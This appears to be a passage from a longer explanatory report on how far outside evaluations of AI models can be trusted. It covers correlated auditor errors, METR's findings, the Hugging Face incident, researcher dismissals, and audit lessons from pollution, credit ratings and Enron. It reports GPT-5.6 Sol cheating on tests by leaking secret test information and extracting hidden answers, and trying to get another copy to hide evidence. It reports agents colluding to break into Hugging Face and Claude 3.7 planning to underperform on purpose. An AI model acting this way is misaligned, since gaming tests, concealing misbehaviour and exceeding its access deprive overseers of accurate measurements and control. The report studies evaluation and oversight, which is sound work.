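If a developer and its auditor each miss 10% of faults, the share that both miss depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. Both will miss 1% of faults when their errors are independent, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when they make exactly the same errors, in which case the auditor finds nothing the developer missed. Adding more auditors with the same weakness doesn't help much either. A panel of n equally correlated auditors is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so when ρ is 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two independent auditors.

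Ghanem and Al-Bander show what follows if the errors are correlated, but they don't measure the correlation in any real audit. They cite another researcher's finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which would imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44. Those judges scored written answers, though, and Ghanem and Al-Bander had not rechecked how the figure was derived.

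Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal audit using a second AI agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Plausible ranges for these assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out false alarms and any testing the human auditors do themselves. They say their results are not evidence about any deployed system, but their warning is still a good reason to grade with a different company's model, or with a mechanical check where one exists.

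### Runs to exclude

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat disputed runs. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

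Sol often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
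|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | METR gave only the estimate |

Counting cheating as failure gives the most reassuring result. This is defensible because the model didn't do the task as intended, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates programming skill, although finding a loophole is also a skill that matters in security. Discarding the attempts, which looks neutral, left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

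In a late 2025 page on cheating, the US standards agency NIST recommends judging a run by the evaluator's intent. A run that exploits a loophole doesn't measure the intended skill, even if the model broke no explicit rule. Counting such runs as successes would penalise models that followed the spirit of the instructions. But evaluators still have to decide what they intended and find the cheating.

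METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a reasonable way to handle a failed measurement, but it made the outside evaluator's conclusion depend partly on the developer's results.

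### Baselines and thresholds in a biology trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was unusually careful, but people could still draw very different headlines from it. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to learn the techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Internet access is a suitable baseline for measuring the risk AI adds, because an attacker without AI could still search the web. Comparing the AI group with people who had no help would probably have made AI look more dangerous.

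The main measure, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so its main result can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI.

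The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. They carried out this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

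The result for growing cells depended on which participants were counted. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended enough sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Counting everyone measures the effect of giving people access to AI, whether or not they persist. Counting only those who persisted may be more relevant to a determined attacker, but it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. Both P values come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled them, leaving the second result on the borderline of significance.

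The researchers also lowered the number of copies of the virus's genetic material that participants had to produce, from 100 billion per millilitre to 20 billion, because participants had received only small volumes of DNA. They made the change after the laboratory work but before the analysts knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues declared no competing interests and report that funders had no authority over the design. The blind analysis makes it harder for a funder to influence the numbers, but people can still choose which of them to put in a headline.

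### The wording of the conclusion

From the same trial, a newspaper could report that AI did not help novices make a virus, that it raised their success by about 40%, or that it might have raised it by as much as 160%. The first version treats a failure to detect an effect as evidence that there was none, the second leaves out the uncertainty, and the third quotes only the top of the range. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, reports both the non-significant main result and a "positive trend". One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), also mentioned signs that AI helped with individual steps. These descriptions are more informative than any of the three newspaper versions, but the trial's formal conclusion that AI "did not substantially increase" completion still sounds firmer than so few successes can justify.

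The comparison implied by a phrase also matters. METR described OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a "low-risk incremental improvement" and gave it a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes. Comparing each model with the one before it saves evaluators from repeating work. But a long series of small improvements can add up to a dangerous ability, so someone also needs to check the total against a fixed threshold.

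The same observation can support opposite conclusions. METR learned that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed misbehaviour, including by trying to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. This sounds alarming, but METR was also partly reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents, because this suggested that the company would catch more serious problems too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is plausible, but if a drop in misbehaviour can be more worrying than the misbehaviour itself, readers need to know in advance what observation would count as bad news.

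### Is red-teaming too loosely defined?

Red-teaming leaves even more of these choices open than a fixed test. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six public exercises on models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat. They found little agreement about the purpose of red-teaming, who should do it or what counted as success. With limited time, some testers kept returning to risks where harmful answers were easy to get, and may have left harder ones untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and companies had no standard for what to report.

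Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", though they accepted that companies could use it productively in private. They proposed a list of questions about each exercise, such as which version of the model was tested, what resources the testers had and what counted as success. Their six cases came from public reports, so the researchers couldn't tell what else the companies were doing.

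Choices of method matter more for claims of safety than for discoveries of faults. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even in a badly run exercise, but a failure to find one means little unless readers know who tried, for how long and with what access.

Reporting has since improved in places. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions and materials it received, and the AEF-1 standard calls for evaluators to disclose the conditions of their work. But TNW reported in September 2026 that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, had found "barely any details" in Astra's system card about a test of how often the model made things up, and couldn't even find the number of questions.

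Kovařík and colleagues point out that a model that can recognise a test may behave well until it is in real use, a problem that clearer definitions wouldn't solve. In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 planned to answer some biology questions wrongly because the instructions said that a high score would prevent its release. It then guessed that this was a test of ethical behaviour and answered correctly. If a model could always tell tests from real use, its good behaviour in even a thousand tests would be no evidence of how it would behave with customers.

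### Honest judgement or motivated choice?

Outsiders usually see only one version of an evaluation. If an evaluator faces eight choices with two defensible options each, there are 2^8, or 256, ways to do the work. Suppose, for illustration, that each choice raises or lowers the estimated risk by 10%. Always picking the milder option would produce 43% of the original estimate (0.9^8), while always picking the more alarming one would produce 214% (1.1^8), about five times as much. In either case, the evaluator could defend every choice separately.

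OpenAI's changes to its announcement of Astra show how hard it is to infer a motive from revised results. TNW, citing an investigation by *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI altered five figures after publication. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while a competing Anthropic model's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Reuel and Hardy accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. Some of the changes also helped Anthropic.

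Both explanations fit the published figures. To choose between them, an outsider would need to see all the runs, including the ones OpenAI didn't publish, and the reasons for each change. Even those records might not be enough, because someone who wants a particular answer can sincerely find the arguments for it more convincing.

A dated record can rule out some motives. Hong and colleagues registered their statistical plan before they learned who had used AI. Without such a record, a researcher could have lowered the threshold after seeing the results, to get the answer a funder wanted, and given the same explanation about small volumes of DNA.

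## How can a company influence an outside evaluation?

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still reach a misleadingly reassuring conclusion if the developer restricts its work. The developer decides whom to invite, how long they can test, which models and records they see, and often what they must leave out of the published report. The developer may have good reasons for these limits, and none of them requires anyone to say something false.

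### Invitations and time

Honest evaluators can get different results because they use different methods. Suppose, for illustration, that a model really fails in 10% of cases, and that the estimates of five evaluators follow a bell curve around this figure with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the five estimates will be:

10 − (1.16 × 2) ≈ 7.7%

A developer that knew which evaluator's methods tended to give low failure figures could hire that evaluator and get an honest report that understated the failures by nearly a quarter. Choosing an auditor for its likely leniency is called opinion shopping. It works only if the differences between evaluators are consistent enough to predict. If they come from chance, the developer gains nothing by choosing in advance, although it could still hire all five and publicise the mildest result.

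The developer also decides when to tell evaluators about a new model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. He expects this to get worse. In that time, an evaluator has to find staff, connect its tests to the new model, run them, investigate anything surprising and write a report. The evaluator can prepare standard tests in advance, but not tests for a feature it hasn't heard of.

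The time with the model can be even shorter. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to and a fifth of the 20-day minimum that is often necessary, according to AEF-1. Nothing in NPR's account suggests that OpenAI withheld the fifth day to avoid a finding, but SecureBio lost a day of testing either way.

Short access does little harm to an evaluation made up of written questions that a computer can run overnight. It matters more when evaluators are looking for rare failures. If a team can complete 50 long test runs a day and sees no failures, four days of testing would rule out failure rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, while 20 days would rule out rates above about 0.3%. More computing power could make up some of the difference, but it can't speed up tests that depend on people. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June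 to August 2025, so an evaluator with only a week of access before a launch couldn't repeat it.

### Models, test questions and staff

When SecureBio evaluates a model, it asks the developer for versions with and without safeguards, and tells readers which it received and whether its access was inadequate. But the developer can refuse the request. It can also change the model's filters after the test, in which case the report would be accurate only for a version that is not in use.

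A developer might also learn the test questions. When evaluators run a test on a developer's servers, the company could in principle record the questions and train its next model on them, which would raise the score without improving the underlying skill. SecureBio forbids this in its contracts and doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests. It also reports only overall scores, so developers can't target particular tasks. As a check, it keeps a separate set of tasks that no outsider sees. If a model did much better on the ordinary tasks than on comparable secret ones, SecureBio would have reason to suspect a leak.

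Evaluators who examine a company's conduct also need to speak to its staff. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo Research can interview under an arrangement OpenAI announced in November 2026. Even if all those employees answer honestly, Apollo might never meet an engineer whose warning a manager ignored.

### The Hugging Face investigation

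METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how strongly access can affect an evaluation. It covers OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who was under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

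The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer was informative, even though the question could look like an attempt to shift the blame. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of its targets could not be broken into by the intended route, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

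The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. A customer or regulator might care about these questions most. METR had itself called for root-cause investigations but acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. After they questioned how it had put together the data and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice:

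| Visit | Records of agents' actions and reasoning | Limit on AI analysis, in tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285, which OpenAI found by searching for signs of the break-in | 40 million |
| August 5–6 | The same set | 180 million |
| August 15–16 | A further, overlapping set of 1,196, for about 1,300 in total | 400 million |

If OpenAI searched only for signs it already knew about, the first set could have missed agents that had helped in other ways. For the third visit, OpenAI provided the records of agents that had used the main message board, where they shared ideas for cheating and planned the attack. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This was a useful check on the developer's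 selection, and few evaluators are able to do one.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was an agent's name. They had thought it meant a stage of a joint project. METR significantly expanded and revised the report after the return visits. If OpenAI had limited the investigators to two days, they would have understood less, even though they would have been just as honest.

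Even six days was too short for three people to read the records, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but said they often had to defer to the agents and had probably missed some errors.

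Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol itself. Its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. METR found no instance of Sol lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that METR would have noticed one. A rival company's model might have been more detached, but using it would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers might have been a reasonable compromise.

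The investigators couldn't question the main model in the attack, which was unreleased and which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, although they could ask for more data and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. METR praised OpenAI's openness, and the company provided far more than it had first planned. But OpenAI could have refused at any stage, and the public would have received a weaker report.

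### Redactions and comments on the draft

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, which would have helped readers judge whether similar behaviour might appear in its products. METR marked such gaps and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they at least know that some information is missing.

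A developer can also influence a report by commenting on the draft. OpenAI's comments led the investigators to correct errors and edit the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such comments can make a report more accurate but also bias it. Suppose a draft contains five sentences that are too harsh and five that are too kind. The developer has much more reason to point out the harsh ones. If it mentions only those, and the evaluator corrects only genuine mistakes, the published report will have half as many errors, but all of them will favour the developer. A second reader with the same access and no stake in the company could look for the remaining errors.

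METR also disclosed that the investigators worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Their concern was partly for the public, which would learn less if companies stopped inviting outsiders, but it still gave them a reason to be gentle.

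OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. The investigators didn't see that report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Someone who read only OpenAI's report might wrongly assume that the investigators had approved all of it.

### Why developers set limits

Limits on evaluators' access are easiest to justify on security grounds. A model without safeguards could do real harm if someone stole it, and every extra person with access makes theft a little more likely. Spying is also a real risk. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a person accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

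Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access", but told its own employees not to share details of its models' architectures, or internal designs. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic said this information had a high risk of leaking. A rival that learned of a better design could copy it without paying for the research.

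Customer privacy matters most when evaluators want records of how people use a released product. These records can include medical questions and business plans, which customers never agreed to show an outside tester. A developer could remove names or let evaluators run searches without reading individual conversations, but either method might hide something important. The Hugging Face investigators mostly avoided this problem because their records came from agents taking a test, but they still left out some search terms that would have identified outside services not yet publicly connected to the incident.

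A company's limits on sharing information can be both justified and convenient for the company. For example, details of a model's architecture may be valuable to a competitor and essential to an evaluator. Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a new design lets the model do more of its thinking in a form people can't read, an evaluator who doesn't know about the design could trust those checks too much. SecureBio's rule that developers may remove business secrets but not unfavourable findings is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when an unfavourable finding is itself a business secret.

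### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over this kind of information. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to October 1, 2026. OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about Astra's design. The Wall Street Journal reported that, before the dismissals, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had sent disappearing messages to an outside safety researcher.

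Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that he believed he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

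Wang gave a different account, reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Its public statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust that the researchers' open letter didn't mention. OpenAI added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups and that it generally keeps employment matters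 private.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what OpenAI thinks the three shared. Disappearing messages are consistent with either a leak or an ordinary wish for privacy, and they may have erased the evidence that would show which. METR declined to comment.

The dismissals could make evaluations less informative even if OpenAI was right. An employee who isn't sure what led to them may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang similarly worried that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both are in a dispute with the company, and no one has measured how OpenAI's staff responded.

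The three researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety groups, to keep its promise to place evaluators inside the company, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi pointed out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, and called the new rules a key early test.

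Korbak and Balesni had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI didn't end the relationship. Later in October, OpenAI said that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood staff inside the company, though METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings, according to The Wall Street Journal. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported on October 31, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and maintain the company's pause on models until independent oversight existed.

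### Researchers without a contract

Many researchers test released models without an agreement with the developer, so they can choose their own questions and publish without asking permission. But they still need an account, and the developer can close it if they break its terms of service. A red-teamer who asks for bomb-making instructions to see whether the model refuses looks much like someone who wants to make a bomb, so an automated system might block both. Researchers could also face legal threats, particularly if they extract private data or try to get around a technical protection.

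At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), many speakers supported "safe harbors", or protections for researchers who test in good faith. A legal safe harbor protects researchers from lawsuits over their research, while a technical one protects their access, for instance by preventing a company from suspending their accounts. Deb Raji, a researcher and auditor, said that AI auditors lacked protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law covered software security testing but needed to explicitly cover other AI risks, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. For example, a chatbot giving worse advice to people with foreign names would be discrimination but not a security flaw.

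Geiger also said that real examples of deterred researchers would help the case for legal protection. This suggests that advocates still needed better evidence of how often researchers were deterred, which is hard to collect because researchers who abandon a project out of fear seldom publish anything about it.

By April 2025, AI developers had adopted some software security practices. Longpre said that safe harbours and rewards for finding conventional security flaws had spread across AI companies, and that Google had paid researchers $12 million in the previous year for flaws in its software. OpenAI and Anthropic were also starting to offer "bug bounties", or payments for reported faults, for other AI problems. But he said that most AI flaws still had no safe harbour. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told the 2024 workshop that her company's programmes had reduced the legal risks for participants,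 although HackerOne has a commercial interest in promoting them. The company offering a bounty also decides which faults qualify, so researchers may get no protection when they investigate questions it would rather avoid.

According to Longpre, people who find a flaw tend to email a single company, post it on social media before someone else gets the credit, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report it. He proposed a standard form with enough detail for others to reproduce the problem, and a system that would send the report to every affected developer. The system would be especially useful for a technique that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, because the researcher might otherwise tell only one company.

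Any safe harbour would need conditions, or criminals could use it by claiming to be researchers. It might require testers to report dangerous flaws privately first and delete any personal data they obtained. An independent body would be a better judge of whether a tester had met the conditions than the developer, which would be assessing the good faith of people who had just embarrassed it.

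## What happened in other industries where the audited party paid?

In a few industries, researchers have measured the effect of companies paying their own auditors. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and then had someone else measure the pollution. Most research on credit ratings, accounting and drug trials compares arrangements that already existed, so it is harder to separate the effect of payment from other differences.

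### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, a factory hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

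*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the pollution audits unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (roughly $200). At that price, some auditors were probably making up readings.

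The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system with four new features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
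- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, or second measurements, of a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

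Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories that were still under the ordinary system, which gave the researchers independent measurements for both groups.

Audits and back-checks differed especially sharply on particles in boiler smoke. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The last two rows of the table cover all the pollutants together and include a gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary.

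| Measure | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when working under the reformed system. The reform therefore seems to have changed how firms behaved, not just attracted more honest ones. Compared with the back-checks, these firms' readings also appeared more accurate under the reformed system, but the difference was not statistically significant.

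A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the reformed system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four researchers' network, reports a 28% reduction. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories. The estimate is sensitive to a few very high readings in the ordinary group, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The researchers argued that these readings were genuine because the factories had long records of violations.

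The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters were therefore the most likely to be penalized after an accurate report, and they had the most reason to clean up.

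Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy may have helped. Auditors' readings in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But no randomly assigned group got the other reforms without the bonuses, so something else could have caused the jump. The researchers also reasoned that some parts would do little on their own. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could keep choosing lenient ones. If auditors simply earned more, they could take the money and carry on as before.

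In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that randomly assigns auditors across the state. The state also began paying auditors centrally, according to a grant report on Grantome, a database of research funding. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the results might fade over time if, for example, back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

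### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings through subscriptions. Photocopiers made it easy to share ratings without paying, and around the same time the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, a model called issuer-pays. An issuer wants a high rating because it can then borrow at a lower interest rate.

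Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) waited until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, to match Moody's. Jiang and colleagues calculated that this increase saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year at the time.

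S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with more potential for a conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees, as one would expect if fees had influenced the ratings. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) argued more favourably that a contract with the issuer should give an agency better access to private information. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors.

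Both explanations could be partly right, because a closer relationship can give an agency better information and also make it more lenient. The bonds that brought in the highest fees may even have been those whose issuers had the most private information to share. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off when good relations with a developer get them better access.

Opinion shopping is a separate problem, and it is easier when the audited party controls the information. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all publicly issued corporate bonds in the United States, even when the issuer refused to pay, because they could use its published accounts. An issuer therefore couldn't avoid their bad ratings by hiring another agency. Banks that sold packages of mortgages, however, could withhold the data from any agency they didn't want to use.

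Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank could take a package of mortgages to a more compliant rating agency if the first one doubted that the package deserved the top rating. An agency that held firm would lose business immediately, but one that gave an undeserved rating might not be penalized for a decade. An unreleased AI model is more like a package of mortgages than a corporate bond, because an evaluator can't assess it without the developer's cooperation.

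More competition among rating agencies may have made corporate ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a competitor to S&P and Moody's. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

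The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, where Fitch had a small share of the market, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated "investment grade", the safer category. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch had grown, which makes it less likely that the ratings got worse because default was harder to predict there.

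They suggested that competition had weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. A good reputation brings in future business, so agencies have less reason to protect it if they expect competitors to take much of that business anyway. But when Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined Fitch's market share in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), they found no link with higher ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries.

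Competition has also had different effects in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that insurance ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also reports that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

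Owners' investments, as well as fees, can affect a rating agency's ratings. Between 2001 and 2010, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which these investors held important stakes. The difference was greater for larger and longer-held stakes, and Moody's ratings of these companies were not more informative. An evaluator with no fees at stake could therefore still favour companies that its owners have invested in.

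Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepted that shopping leads agencies to inflate ratings but argued that stopping it wouldn't be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency assigned its work at random would have little reason to work hard, even if it had little reason to be lenient. Gujarat's reforms gave auditors a reason to work hard by checking their readings and paying more for accurate ones.

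### Enron and the accounting reforms

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating its profits. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. The fees are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show whether Andersen would have acted differently if it had sold only the audit, which alone brought in about $25 million that year.

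Andersen's other clients soon left, so its ruined reputation was eventually a severe punishment. Scholl argues that this threat has since become less credible, because governments don't want to lose another of the few large accounting firms. As an example of a light penalty, he cites a $745,000 fine for accountants who had worked for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

The US Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of the board, instead of the company's managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change their audit firm regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this.

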